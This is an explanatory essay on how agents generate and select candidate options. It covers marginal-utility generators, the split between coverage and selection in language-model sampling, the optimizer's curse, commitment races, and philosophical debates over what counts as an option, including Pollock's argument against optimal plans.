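Since the agent chooses only the best candidate, a new one is worth adding only if it beats everything on the list. Its *marginal utility* is the amount by which it raises the list's best value. In the umbrella problem, an agent that has thought of "always" (35) and "never" (70) gains 7 by adding "only when the forecast is rainy" (77). If it first adds "when cloudy or rainy" (71.05), it gains 1.05 from that policy and then only 5.95 from the best one. Once the best policy is on the list, adding any other gains nothing, however good that policy is on its own.

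Ahmad, Lelis and Bowling (2020), in *Marginal Utility for Planning in Continuous or Large Discrete Action Spaces*, trained a neural network to generate candidates that maximize this quantity. They criticized earlier work for training generators to make proposals that are good on average, because a planner that tests its proposals and picks one needs only one of them to be excellent.

The obvious remedy is to reward the network for its best candidate. But then only that candidate receives a training signal, and the network learns nothing from the others. Ahmad and colleagues wrote the best value as a sum of steps. If *q_i* is the best value among the first *i* of *m* candidates, then

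*q_m* = *q*₁ + (*q*₂ − *q*₁) + … + (*q_m* − *q*_(*m*−1)).

Each bracket is the marginal utility of one candidate, so every candidate that beats its predecessors gets a training signal. But a network can also widen the gap between a candidate and its predecessors by making the predecessors worse. To prevent this, the training procedure holds the predecessors' values fixed when it computes each step.

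The main test was the last shot of a round in simulated curling, a sport in which players slide stones towards a target on ice. There are infinitely many possible combinations of speed and angle, and both vary slightly when a shot is played. The network proposed up to 32 shots for each position, and a standard planner tried them in the simulator and picked one. The researchers then played the chosen shot 1,000 times in each of 3,072 test positions.

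When the planner could choose only from the given list, the new generator beat three hand-written ones built on detailed knowledge of curling. It also beat a network trained to imitate a planner's preferred shots, by more than 0.15 points per shot, which can add up to over a full point in a ten-round game. The planner was the same in each case, so the gain came from the candidates. When the planner could also add shots, every generator did better, but the new one stayed considerably ahead when the planner could run only a few trials.

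The reason seems to be diversity. The imitating network put nearly all its candidates in one region of the space of shots, while the new generator spread them over separate regions. In a second game, which required choosing three cells on a grid, rewarding only the best candidate worked just as well as the marginal measure, so that measure probably helps mainly where learning is hard. Ahmad and colleagues tested single acts, with a simulator that made evaluation fairly accurate. By the formula above, a varied list helps most under those conditions and would help less if the agent could hardly tell its candidates apart.

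### Proposed but not picked

Research on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text, offers data on both steps. A model can generate hundreds of answers to one question, and if researchers know the right answer they can check whether it was among them. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review, calls for three separate measurements:

- *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct
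- *conditional selection accuracy*, the share of those covered problems on which the system picks a correct candidate
- *returned-answer accuracy*, the share of all problems that the system finally gets right, which is the product of the first two

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the difference between coverage and final accuracy as its measure of what selection loses.

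*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) puts the two steps into one formula. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, the chance of returning a correct one from *n* answers is

S_n = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) A_n(*k*), where the sum runs over *k* from 0 to *n*.

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways that *k* of the *n* answers can be correct, and A_n(*k*) is the chance that the selector then picks a correct one. If *p* = 0.01, success with a perfect selector rises from 10% at ten answers to 63% at a hundred and 99% at five hundred, while success with a random selector stays at 1% for any number of answers.

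Accuracy can be limited by the candidate list or by the choice made from it. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), a model predicted which stance a particular person would take. When it listed several possible stances with a probability for each, the list included the right one for 73.2% of people, but the model picked it for only 34.8% of those. With a method that selects by agreement among similar answers, the right stance was among the candidates for only 33.8% of people, but the method picked it for 81% of those. Multiplying the two rates for each method gives similar overall accuracy, about 25% for the first and 27% for the second.

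*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) divides the failures further. A model wrote 500 programs for each task and also generated tests, which a selection method used to choose among the programs. This can fail because the selection rule doesn't use all the information in the test results, because the tests don't separate good programs from bad ones, or because none of the programs is good. The last column is derived from the paper's other figures.

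| Set of tasks | Solved | Lost by the selection rule | Lost by uninformative tests | No correct candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |

On LiveCodeBench, perfect evaluation would have raised the score from 26% to 43%, and solving the other 57% of tasks would have required a better generator. On BigCodeBench, the two evaluation columns together accounted for more of the lost score than missing candidates did.

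In other systems, either generating candidates or selecting among them clearly matters more. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system for visual puzzles whose selector achieved about 95% of what perfect selection from its five candidates would have. For a given puzzle, either most of the candidates were correct or none were, so selection could make little difference. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), where models turned machine code back into readable source code, perfect selection from 100 candidates would have beaten random selection by 16 to 33 percentage points. That comparison excludes inputs for which no candidate compiled, so it understates the failures of generation.

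The main source of failure can also shift within a single project. In *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026), a model proposes terms for a scientific equation and a separate procedure selects among them. Selection caused 64% of the remaining failures on the problems used for development, but on problems held back for the final test, 73% occurred because the model had never proposed the necessary terms. Someone who had looked only at the development problems would have worked on improving selection instead of the model's proposals.

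Generating more candidates can make the final choice less accurate. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why this happens in systems that return their most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten tries have a 97% chance of including the right answer. But as the number of tries grows, the wrong answer becomes almost certain to be the most common answer, and the system is right less often than if it had answered once.

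On other problems, the chance of generating a correct answer is zero. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) calls these blind spots and distinguishes them from cases where a correct answer was possible but didn't turn up. Longer lists help only in the second case. The agent who doesn't think of borrowing might have either problem, and a single failure wouldn't show which.

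Coverage can also make generation look better than it is. On a set of formal geometry problems, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a correct answer among 16 attempts for 69% of problems, while the selection method returned one for 38%. But when another model checked the reasoning behind a sample of the correct answers, it rejected most of it. A correct answer reached by bad reasoning raises coverage even though a selector has no good reason to pick it.

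We can infer little from these percentages about human decisions or about policies for dealing with Omega, because researchers could check the answer to each question, and someone choosing how to live can't do that. But in those cases we can still ask whether a better option was on the list before blaming the ranking.

### The optimizer's curse

A longer list also makes the agent more likely to overrate its choice. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three options that are all worth exactly zero. The agent's estimate of each option is right on average, but has an independent error with standard deviation 1. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, it overrates that option by 0.85 on average, because the highest estimate tends to be one with a favourable error.

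With ten worthless options the average disappointment is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51. These figures match the earlier ones because the calculation is the same, except that the agent is now selecting errors. When the options differ in true value, the agent selects partly for value and partly for error. Suppose the true values have standard deviation 1, the errors are independent of them, and *r* = 0.5. On average, the winner of ten has an estimate 3.08 above the mean and a true value 0.77 above it. For the winner of a hundred, the figures are 5.02 and 1.25. Going from ten candidates to a hundred therefore raises the winner's average true value by 0.48 and the average disappointment by 1.45.

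So disappointment alone is no reason to prefer a short list. A long list does harm when the agent compares the inflated winner with something whose value it knows, or when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose an agent has one familiar option, known to be worth 1, and some untested options that are all worth 0 but whose estimates have errors with standard deviation 1. The agent wrongly picks an untested option 16% of the time when there is one, 82% of the time when there are ten, and almost always when there are a hundred. Its expected result falls from 0.84 to 0.18 to almost 0. This danger led Demski to add programs to his agent's list slowly. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* describes a similar effect in language models, where a larger pool can favour answers that score well with an automatic judge but are worse.

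Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as evidence and combining it with a prior expectation about options of that kind. In the example with *r* = 0.5, the agent should multiply each estimate's distance from the mean by *r*², or 0.25. That turns 3.08 into 0.77, which is the correct average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers use a hierarchical analysis, which can use the whole set of estimates to learn how far to move each one toward the mean. When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction changes what the agent expects but not how the options rank. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others, because it moves the noisiest ones furthest toward the mean.

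The correction needs a prior, and a wrong prior can make a good option look bad. For example, an agent that assumes all strange policies are worthless will shrink its estimate of the value of paying Omega to zero.

### When the first policy settles the game

So far, a policy's value has not depended on when the agent found it. In games with other players it can. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are these, with yours first:

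| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| You go straight | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If you are sure whether the other driver will swerve or go straight, you should do the opposite. The policy "wait and do the opposite of what they do" never leads to a crash, but a driver who knows you have adopted it will go straight, so you will swerve and get −10. "Always go straight" earns you 10 against someone who waits to see what you do, and −100 against someone who also always goes straight.

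Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, points out that the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, provided the other one sees it happen. Each driver then has a reason to commit before learning what the other will do. A driver counts as second if they know about the other's commitment when they make their own, even if they only worked it out by thinking, so the order depends little on timing.

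This gives the search for policies a new kind of drawback. When you look for a good policy in Chicken, you have to think about the other driver, and you may discover that they have already settled on going straight. You might then wish you had thought less and committed earlier. With these payoffs, committing is better than swerving if you believe the other driver will swerve with a probability above 0.9. If two drivers are each 95% sure that the other will swerve, both will commit, each expecting to gain 4.5 on average, and both will lose 100.

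Kokotajlo considers the objection that agents clever enough to make such commitments would foresee the crash and make better ones. He replies that the pressure to commit early makes them choose before they have thought enough to foresee it. They might even commit to something that sounds decent, such as punishing bullies, and later find that they disagree about what counts as bullying. He isn't certain that any of this is a big problem in practice.

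Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updateless agents face this problem too, even though they already act as they would have committed to act. Some of the policies that such an agent ranks make its act depend on what the other player does. These policies protect it from a crash, but they let the other player manipulate it and give up the bargaining power it would have if it ignored the other player. The agent can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use. If that later decision depends on the facts, the other player can exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent is still ignoring them. Which policy looks best depends on the prior, so two updateless agents with different priors may choose policies that lead to a crash.

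Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this makes updateless agents sound afraid of information. In his view, such an agent can learn anything safely, because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this description but thought the difficulty remained, since the earlier self still has to choose the responses and may choose badly. Another commenter thought updatelessness was not the cause, because problems with several players do not reduce to problems with one, and Soto largely agreed.

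A third reply adds a policy to the list. If the other driver has committed to going straight, you could also go straight with a small probability *s*. Their expected payoff is then 10(1 − *s*) − 100*s*, which is below zero if *s* is more than 1/11. A driver who foresees this does better by agreeing that both should swerve. But the policy deters only drivers who foresee it. Against someone who has already committed, it lowers your own expected payoff from −10 to about −18 when *s* is just above 1/11. Soto asked why you would still want to carry out the policy then, and why the other driver should share your idea of a fair outcome rather than punish you for it.

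The same commenter suggested that an updateless agent on a real computer would always act on the best policy it has found so far. The timing of the other player's prediction then matters, because that player responds to the policy the agent has reached by that point.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that there is little time pressure, because both players can think for as long as they like provided each commits before looking at the other's commitment (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It also recommends commitments that limit the damage if they conflict. Suppose two players claim shares of a pie. Each destroys the part of the other's share that exceeds what its own claim leaves over, plus half a point for every point by which it ends up short of its own claim. If both claim 51%, each ends up with 47%, a small loss.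 But two claims of 60% leave each player with 20%, and two claims of two thirds leave nothing, so the scheme works only if the players' ideas of a fair share are already close.

The post has what might be a fatal flaw, which its author found later. A player could add an exception to its policy and give way to anyone who committed without knowing about the exception. If players add it, an agent that considers only "always go straight" can still come out ahead. They might add it because it seems harmless, since nobody can commit in order to exploit an exception they don't know about.

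## What counts as an option

Our earlier agent, with $20 in its wallet, refuses Omega because it doesn't think of borrowing the other $80 from a friend. We could say that it passed up an option, or that borrowing was never an option for it. The expected utility formula can't settle which is right, because it ranks whatever propositions we put into it. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that even the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility. Nobody ought to make that proposition true, because nobody can. A theory of choice therefore needs a rule for which propositions count as options, and philosophers disagree about whether that rule should include actions the agent has never thought of.

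### Acts the agent can perform

The simplest rule is that an option is any act the agent can perform. Borrowing then counts, since the agent only has to ask. (Hedden attributes this view to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis, though Schwarz thinks he misreads them.)

The same act can be described in many ways, and some descriptions contain facts that the agent doesn't know. In an example from Schwarz, you find a shrub with blueberries on it, but you suspect that they are poisonous tutsan berries. You can eat a blueberry by eating from this shrub. Suppose you are 90% sure that the berries are poisonous, a blueberry is worth 5 to you and poisoning is worth −100. "Eat a berry from this shrub" has an expected utility of 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.5. But "eat a blueberry" has an expected utility of 5, because blueberries aren't poisonous. If "eat a blueberry" counts as an option,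 you ought to eat the berry.

In Hedden's example, a hiker named Jane reaches a raging creek that is mid-thigh deep. She could in fact ford it, which would save her a detour, but she seriously doubts that she can. Fording the creek means getting across, so its expected utility leaves out what would happen if she tried and failed.

Lewis proposed that options are the most detailed propositions an agent can make true at will. Schwarz objects that someone who can raise a hand at will can also make it true that they raise a hand *and* Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. That conjunction is more detailed than "I raise my hand", so it replaces it as the option. By the same reasoning, every option contains every fact outside the agent's control, including the fact that the berries are blueberries.

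On Schwarz's own account of ability, you can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if some possible variation in your beliefs and desires would lead you to make it. The agent facing Omega would have asked for a loan if it had believed that its friend would lend it the money, so it can borrow. Schwarz leaves it vague which variations are possible. He asks, for instance, whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation for someone terrified of them. This vagueness also affects policies, because thinking of a new policy may require a new concept as well as a new belief.

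### Acts the agent may be unable to try

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, argues that the standard formula works only for acts that an agent is certain to be able to perform, and that there are no such acts. Suppose you would enjoy a film more than an evening with a book, but you need a bus to get to the cinema and there is a 50% chance of a strike. The expected value of going to the film is the value of the evening if you go, so the risk of a strike doesn't lower it, even though that risk obviously matters to your choice.

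Even if we rank attempts instead, some may be unavailable, because what you can try depends on what you believe when the time comes. If someone shows you a wooden block, burns it and then asks you to paint it red, you can't try. If the burning was a trick that fooled you, you still can't try, although another person could paint the block. Pollock adds that you may also be unable to try something because you have no plan for doing it. An agent who hasn't thought of borrowing is in roughly this position.

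He also rejects ranking decisions, because a decision can have consequences separate from those of the act. Deciding to run for Congress might anger your wife and make you feel guilty, even though once you ran, she would get excited about the campaign and you would see that running was right.

Pollock's solution is to change the measure. Let *nil* stand for doing none of the alternatives. The score of an act A is

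P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(nil, given that you can try A)],

where EV is the ordinary expected value. Suppose you get $10 whatever you do. Doing A brings another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. You can certainly do B, which brings another $1. You should choose A. If we simply multiplied the value of each attempt by the chance of being able to make it, A would get 0.5 × $20 = $10 and B would get $11, which is the wrong order. On Pollock's measure, A scores 0.5 × ($20 − $10) = $5 and B scores $1.

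The measure looks as if Pollock had built it to fit the examples, and he concedes as much. But he proves that it ranks acts in the same order as ordinary expected value ranks the corresponding *conditional policies*. The conditional policy for A tells the agent to attempt A if it can make the attempt. It is worth

P(can) × EV(try A) + P(cannot) × EV(nil, given that you cannot).

Doing nothing is worth

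P(can) × EV(nil, given that you can) + P(cannot) × EV(nil, given that you cannot).

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the terms for "cannot" and leaves Pollock's measure. In the example, the policy for A is worth 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15, the policy for B is worth $11, and doing nothing is worth $10.

So on Pollock's theory, even someone choosing between a film and a book is choosing between policies. These are very small policies that prescribe what to do if an attempt is possible and prescribe nothing otherwise. The agent evaluates them by its present beliefs, so the theory is not updateless.

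Pollock stipulates that an act scores zero if there is no chance that the agent can try it. If having no idea of borrowing makes an agent unable to try it, borrowing scores no better than doing nothing, and the agent makes no mistake by not borrowing. An agent planning ahead might instead give itself a probability *g* of thinking of the loan when the time comes. The policy is then worth *g* × $4,950 more than doing nothing, as in the earlier calculation. But an agent can calculate this only if it has already thought of borrowing. Pollock's measure can discount a listed option but cannot add one, and the paper takes the list of alternatives as given.

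### Decisions as options

Hedden thinks we should evaluate decisions, even though deciding has side effects. He counts the good and bad effects of deciding as a reason for his view, since someone choosing what to decide should care about them. He requires that an agent be able to take each of its options and believe that it can, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

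The last condition comes from a variation on the creek example. Jane has a double with the same beliefs and desires, but the double is too weak to cross. If fording the creek is an option for Jane but not for her double, then Jane ought to ford it and her double ought to turn back, yet neither can tell which of them she is. Hedden concludes that your options are all and only the decisions you can now make. Both women can decide to ford the creek, and the calculation includes the chance that a woman who decides to ford it will fail to cross.

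Whether Hedden's theory counts an unconsidered policy as an option depends on what it takes to be able to make a decision, which he leaves open. He discusses one view, from the philosopher Michael Bratman, that you can decide to do anything unless you believe your decision would be ineffective. An agent that has never thought of borrowing has no such belief, so it can decide to borrow, or to follow any other policy it has never considered. A stricter view, which Hedden also thinks is compatible with his theory, requires a belief that the decision would be effective, and that seems to rule out all of these policies. But he does say that an agent may be in a position to know what it ought to do even if it fails to consider the question, which suggests the more inclusive reading.

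Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that what you can decide also depends on the outside world. Suppose you can invest your savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper, and a guardian angel will interfere with your brain if you are about to decide on the woodchipper. You can't make that decision, although nothing in your mind indicates this. Koon argues more generally that anyone could have a duplicate in the same mental state who dies in the next instant, struck by lightning or an unseen bus. The duplicate has no time even to make a decision, and so has no options. If your options depended only on your mental state, you wouldn't have any either.

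Koon therefore drops Hedden's last condition and returns to treating options as acts. For him, an option specifies how the agent will move every muscle and direct every mental faculty under its control over a short interval. The opening movements of asking for a loan are part of such an option whether or not the agent has thought of the loan. No one could list all these combinations, but Koon suspects that any sufficiently detailed account of options will also produce too many to list.

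In *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) still treats options as decisions, but the agent's own perspective determines which decisions count. In a typical case, your options are the decisions you are certain you can make. You could be certain and wrong, as in the case of the angel, so Mullen changes the wording of the basic rule to require that an agent do as much of the best option as it can.

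Another difficulty is that you may doubt your own power to decide. Schwarz gives the example of a demon that may strike you down if it detects that you are about to decide to turn left. This danger seems to be a reason not to decide on left, but it drops out of the calculation. If you do make the decision, the demon can't have stopped you, so your probability of being struck, given that you decide to turn left, is zero. Mullen deals with such doubts by treating options as counterfactuals about decisions, which don't resemble acts. A counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if something else were true, and it can hold even if you never make the decision.

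It is hard to see how an agent could be certain that it can make a decision it has never considered. So borrowing is not an option on Mullen's account, unless we count the certainties the agent would have if somebody asked.

### Options that describe nothing

Schwarz traces the difficulty to two conflicting demands on how we describe options. The description must be weak enough not to settle anything the agent is unsure about, which rules out "eat a blueberry". It must also be strong enough to distinguish the act from every other act the agent could perform. In an example Schwarz takes from Jeffrey, an experienced marksman can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways and adjusts his hold to the wind. "Shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish these acts. A list of the exact forces in his joints would, but the marksman doesn't know what those forces are. Treating decisions as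 the options runs into the same problem. If deciding on one exact set of forces were an option for him, he would be irrational not to win a prize offered for making that decision.

Schwarz illustrates his solution with a robot. Its motor command L normally moves it to the left, but may fail to if the floor is slippery. We give the robot a new item, L\*, to which it can assign probabilities. L\* doesn't describe the command, the movement or anything else, and its only connection with L is that choosing L\* triggers L. The robot might learn from experience that it moves left 80% of the time after choosing L\*, and it can lower that figure when it is told that the floor is wet. Schwarz proposes modeling human options in the same way, with a "virtual" proposition for each inner state that can control what a person does, including a commitment to travel to Paris. These propositions exclude one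 another without implying anything about the world, so they meet both demands.

On this model, an agent can have options it isn't aware of. The agent facing Omega has a tag for whatever inner state would make it ask its friend for money, but it doesn't assign a high probability to getting a loan if it chooses that tag. Failing to think of an option would then be a failure to predict what an option leads to, and generation would become part of evaluation. That seems a fair description of borrowing, since the agent knows how to ask for things. It fits large policies less well. A policy for ten yes-or-no observations has 1,024 entries, and until the agent has worked them out, it probably has no inner state that would commit it to them, so there is nothing to tag.

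Schwarz also remarks that any decision table we draw up omits countless options, such as sitting down at a road junction to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that the omissions rarely affect the verdict. They don't affect it if the omitted options are worse than the best one listed, but they do for an agent that considers only "always" and "never" in the umbrella problem, because it leaves out a better option.

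### Options as mental representations

Psychologists who study how people come up with options need a definition of "option" that allows for people failing to think of one. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define options as mental representations of candidates for goal-directed action. If you consider going to see a painting tomorrow, not knowing that the museum will be closed, you have generated an option, even though it has no chance of success. If you only daydream about going, you haven't generated an option, because you aren't considering whether to go.

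The content of an option can also appear in a goal or a plan. "Start exercising daily" is an option while you are weighing it against a diet, but it becomes a goal once you intend to achieve it. A plan, as they use the term, involves commitment and a sequence of steps. People may generate options without conscious effort, and sometimes without a goal, as when someone with an unexpected free day notices the film listings in a newspaper.

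A conference abstract, *Options as mentalia* (2026), defends a similar view, which it calls *mentalism about options*. It defines options as representations of courses of behaviour that agents take to be feasible for themselves. The rival view holds that options exist outside the mind, so someone choosing a restaurant has every restaurant in town as an option, including the ones they have never heard of. Under mentalism, the set of options is always finite, because a person can form only finitely many representations. The set can still be complex, since a single representation can be of a rule that covers infinitely many situations.

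The abstract distinguishes two ways for an option to be missing. Someone may never become a doctor because they lack the information to imagine it, or because they can imagine it but don't believe that people like them become doctors. Similarly, the agent in front of Omega may not think of its friend, or it may think of its friend and wrongly assume that the answer would be no. More ideas would help only in the first case, because in the second the agent had the idea but misjudged its chances. That judgment looks like evaluation, even though it happens before the agent adds the option to its list.

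On both definitions, a policy that nobody has thought of is not an option for anyone. Kalis and colleagues conclude that people can never act on a possibility they don't see as an option, so the options they generate partly determine how good their decisions are.

### The dilemma about unconsidered options

If we judge a choice only against the options the agent represented, it is easier for an agent with a shorter list to be rational. The agent that thinks only of "always" and "never", and leaves its umbrella at home whatever the forecast, has chosen perfectly by this standard, though it gets 70 when it could have had 77. An agent with only one idea cannot choose wrongly, so people could protect themselves from criticism by refusing to listen to suggestions.

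Now suppose that all available options count. As Koon observes, telling an agent to take its best option gives it no guidance if it has never thought of that option. We would also be wrong to predict that it will take that option, and it seems unfair to blame it for not doing so. Ten yes-or-no observations allow roughly 10^308 policies, so an agent that can't work backwards through the problem will almost never have thought of the best one. Nearly every choice would then count as a mistake, whether the agent had thought carefully or not at all.

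Koon argues that problems of this kind arise whenever agents can be wrong about what they are able to do, and that no account of options can prevent this, because nobody can rule out the unseen bus. He doesn't conclude that we should count only represented options. Still, an agent that falsely believes it has an option will often find out when it tries to take it, while an agent that has missed an option may never find out.

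Part of the conflict goes away if we separate two uses of the word "option". Kalis and colleagues want to study what people choose among, so the candidate list is the right set for them. To measure what an agent lost, we need the available options. We can consistently say that the agent chose the best option on its list and that its policy was worth $4,950 less than another one. Whether the agent made a mistake is still in dispute.

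### Blaming the thinking and not the choice

A natural reply is that we judge the choice against the candidate list and separately judge the thinking that produced the list. Koon allows for something like this in the case of a driver who drank too much at dinner and cannot swerve in time to avoid a pedestrian. It may be fair to blame her for the accident because she drank, even though she could not have swerved. He makes the same exception for people whose ignorance of an option is a foreseeable result of their own negligence. Hedden, too, says that someone who acts sensibly on foolish beliefs deserves criticism for the beliefs and not for the act.

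The reply has plausible implications in ordinary cases. If the agent refused Omega after a second's thought with its friend standing beside it, its choice was fine but its thinking was careless. If the best policy required an idea that nobody had ever had, the agent was unlucky, and neither its choice nor its thinking was at fault.

But thinking is partly a choice. Perhaps the agent should have spent a minute asking itself who could lend it money. If that never occurred to it, we can ask whether "think about who could lend me money" was one of its options, and the dilemma returns. Judging the agent's earlier thinking only moves the problem back a step. At some point ideas either come to the agent or they don't, and we are then judging a habit or a capacity, for which "choose the best option" is no help as a standard.

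Koon suggests a possible standard, following Derek Parfit. One sense of "ought" depends on what the agent believes it can do, and another on what it ought to believe it can do, given its evidence. In the second sense, borrowing is an option, because the agent can see its friend and knows that friends lend money. A policy for dealing with Omega was not an option for someone who, before the toss, had no reason to think that Omega existed. This roughly matches common sense. For large policies, however, the standard is far too demanding. Each of the 10^308 policies is just a table of instructions, and an agent that can follow one has good evidence that it could follow any other. The best policy is therefore among its options, and missing it is a mistake after all. To avoid this result, we would have to say how much thinking an agent ought to do about its evidence, which is what the standard was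 supposed to settle.

An agent choosing between policies can also do badly when neither its choice nor any single stretch of its thinking seems to be at fault. In the coin example from the LessWrong wiki, an agent that thinks of "always $20" after tails but not after heads gets nothing, even though it ranks its candidates correctly in both cases. Suppose the coin lands tails. The agent has thought of the best policy and chosen it, so nothing it actually did can be criticised. Its thinking after heads would have been worse, but that thinking never took place. If the agent had fixed its list of candidates before the toss, it would have got at least $10, even if "always $10" was the only policy on the list.

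## Pollock's argument that there is no best plan to find

Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* (2006) that there is no best plan to find. If he is right, the problem with a poor list of candidate plans can't be that it leaves out the best one. He was thinking about how to design robots that act on their own, such as a rover exploring a strange planet, but his argument covers any agent with limited computing power and a whole world to deal with.

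### Why acts come in groups

Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver to the same place in a one-ton truck. Both loads fit, but carrying them together could damage the springs. Each delivery is worth 10, each trip costs 1, and the risk to the springs costs 5 on average. (Pollock gives no figures for this example or for the office robot below, so the ones here are invented.) The agent compares three acts:

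- take the gold alone: 10 − 1 = 9
- take the silver alone: 10 − 1 = 9
- take both on one trip: 20 − 1 − 5 = 14

The last act ranks first. But if there is time for two trips, the agent can get 9 + 9 = 18. The agent should therefore take only the gold, because that act belongs to a better group of acts, even though it ranks below taking both.

Acts can also interfere with each other. A delivery robot with a low battery might do best to recharge before it delivers a package. But if it chooses the cheap charging station across town, where it has other work for the rest of the afternoon, it might do better to deliver the package first. It could also keep the original order and pay more at a nearer station. Choosing the best order and the best station separately doesn't guarantee the best combination.

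Such groups of acts are plans. Pollock concludes that we should choose between plans, then perform an act because a plan we have chosen prescribes it. In *Are Plans Necessary?*, McDermott (2008) considers the same alternative to the classical theory, in which the options are courses of action that extend into the future.

A defender of act-level theory could reply that an act's expected utility should reflect what the agent will do afterwards. Taking the gold alone is then worth 18 to an agent that is sure to come back for the silver, so the formula works in this case. But an agent can't count on a second trip unless it has thought of making one, so it is already considering a plan, even if we describe it as ranking acts.

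### The extension argument

We can rank plans by expected value and adopt the best only if we know which plans are rivals, because if two plans don't conflict, an agent can adopt both.

Pollock imagines an office robot that must copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Suppose a delivery is worth 12, and the whole job costs 2 for office 1 and 4 for office 2. The plans are worth 10 and 8. The robot could carry out both, but the second copy would be useless, so it would get 12 − 2 − 4 = 6. Pollock says that two plans *compete weakly* if merging them produces a plan with a lower expected value than at least one of them had alone. (They compete strongly if carrying out one makes the other impossible.)

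Two plans can each weakly compete with a third without competing with each other, so weak competition doesn't sort plans into separate lists of alternatives. Suppose a bride wants something borrowed and something blue, but not two of either. One item is borrowed, a second is both borrowed and blue, and a third is blue. The second competes with each of the others, but she can have the first and third together. Pollock therefore considers a rule that needs no such list: adopt a plan if and only if no weak competitor has a higher expected value.

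By this rule the robot shouldn't go to office 2. But suppose recharging its battery is worth 5 and refilling the printer is worth 4, wherever it delivers the document:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| office 1 | 10 |
| office 2, then recharge | 13 |
| office 1, then recharge | 15 |
| office 2, then recharge and refill the printer | 17 |

Each plan in the table loses to the one below it. "Office 1" and "office 2, then recharge" are competitors because merging them gives 6 + 5 = 11, which is less than 13. Office 1 is still the better place to deliver the document, and the robot could recharge after going there too. But the rule compares whole plans, and adding a useful, unrelated errand can always make a losing plan win. If there is always another errand to add, every plan has a better competitor, so the robot may not adopt any plan under the rule.

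Pollock argues that banning plans that combine unrelated errands would also ban the two trips with the truck, since delivering gold and delivering silver are separate goals.

Under a narrower ban, we would compare only plans that serve the same goals. We could then compare the two trips with the single trip, but not "office 2, then recharge" with "office 1". However, agents also have to choose between goals. If the robot has enough charge to deliver the document or the mail but not both, we can't rank the two plans under this rule. And if we also allow comparisons between plans that exclude each other, the trick of adding a step works again, because "deliver the mail, then recharge" excludes delivering the document first just as "deliver the mail" does.

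Pollock's conclusion that optimality is undefined for *local* plans, which have limited aims, depends on there nearly always being something else worth doing. That is surely true of people, but if the robot's whole world contained only these three errands, "office 1, then recharge and refill the printer" would be worth 19 and nothing would beat it. The argument also leaves open whether a plan that already includes everything the agent will ever do could be the best one.

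### Plans for everything

Pollock calls a plan *universal* if it prescribes what to do in every situation for the rest of the agent's existence, which makes it a complete policy. Nobody can extend a universal plan by adding an errand, and any two universal plans conflict somewhere, so we can rank them all by expected value. The extension argument therefore doesn't apply to Dai's updateless theory, which ranks maps that cover every possible input.

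Pollock's argument also applies to a policy that covers every situation in one small problem. Carrying an umbrella only when the forecast is rainy was worth 77, and always carrying it was worth 35. But if selling your car is worth 50, "always carry the umbrella, and sell the car" is worth 85. We also can't always solve the small problem first and fit the answer into the larger one. If the charging point is next to office 2, recharging after a delivery there might be worth 3 more, and "office 2, then recharge" would be worth 16, against 15 for office 1. The best delivery plan would then not be part of the best plan for delivering and recharging.

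Universal plans are far too large to write out. Pollock considers an agent that notices only 300 yes-or-no features of the world, far fewer than a person does. It can distinguish 2^300, or about 10^90, situations, and a universal plan must prescribe what to do in each. By the estimate he uses, the universe contains only about 10^78 elementary particles.

But the number of situations doesn't determine whether an agent can find the best plan, as one of Pollock's own examples shows. In it, 300 blocks sit on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove that block. You get $100 for every block removed, and each push costs $2. Half the blocks, on average, are greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. You have 300 chances to push a button. Between pushes you can pay $1 to see which blocks are left on the table, but not which are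 greasy.

Everyone Pollock gave this problem to quickly answered that one should push each button once and never look. Yet there are more than 10^744 possible states of knowledge, and none of the planning programs he surveyed at the time could solve the problem.

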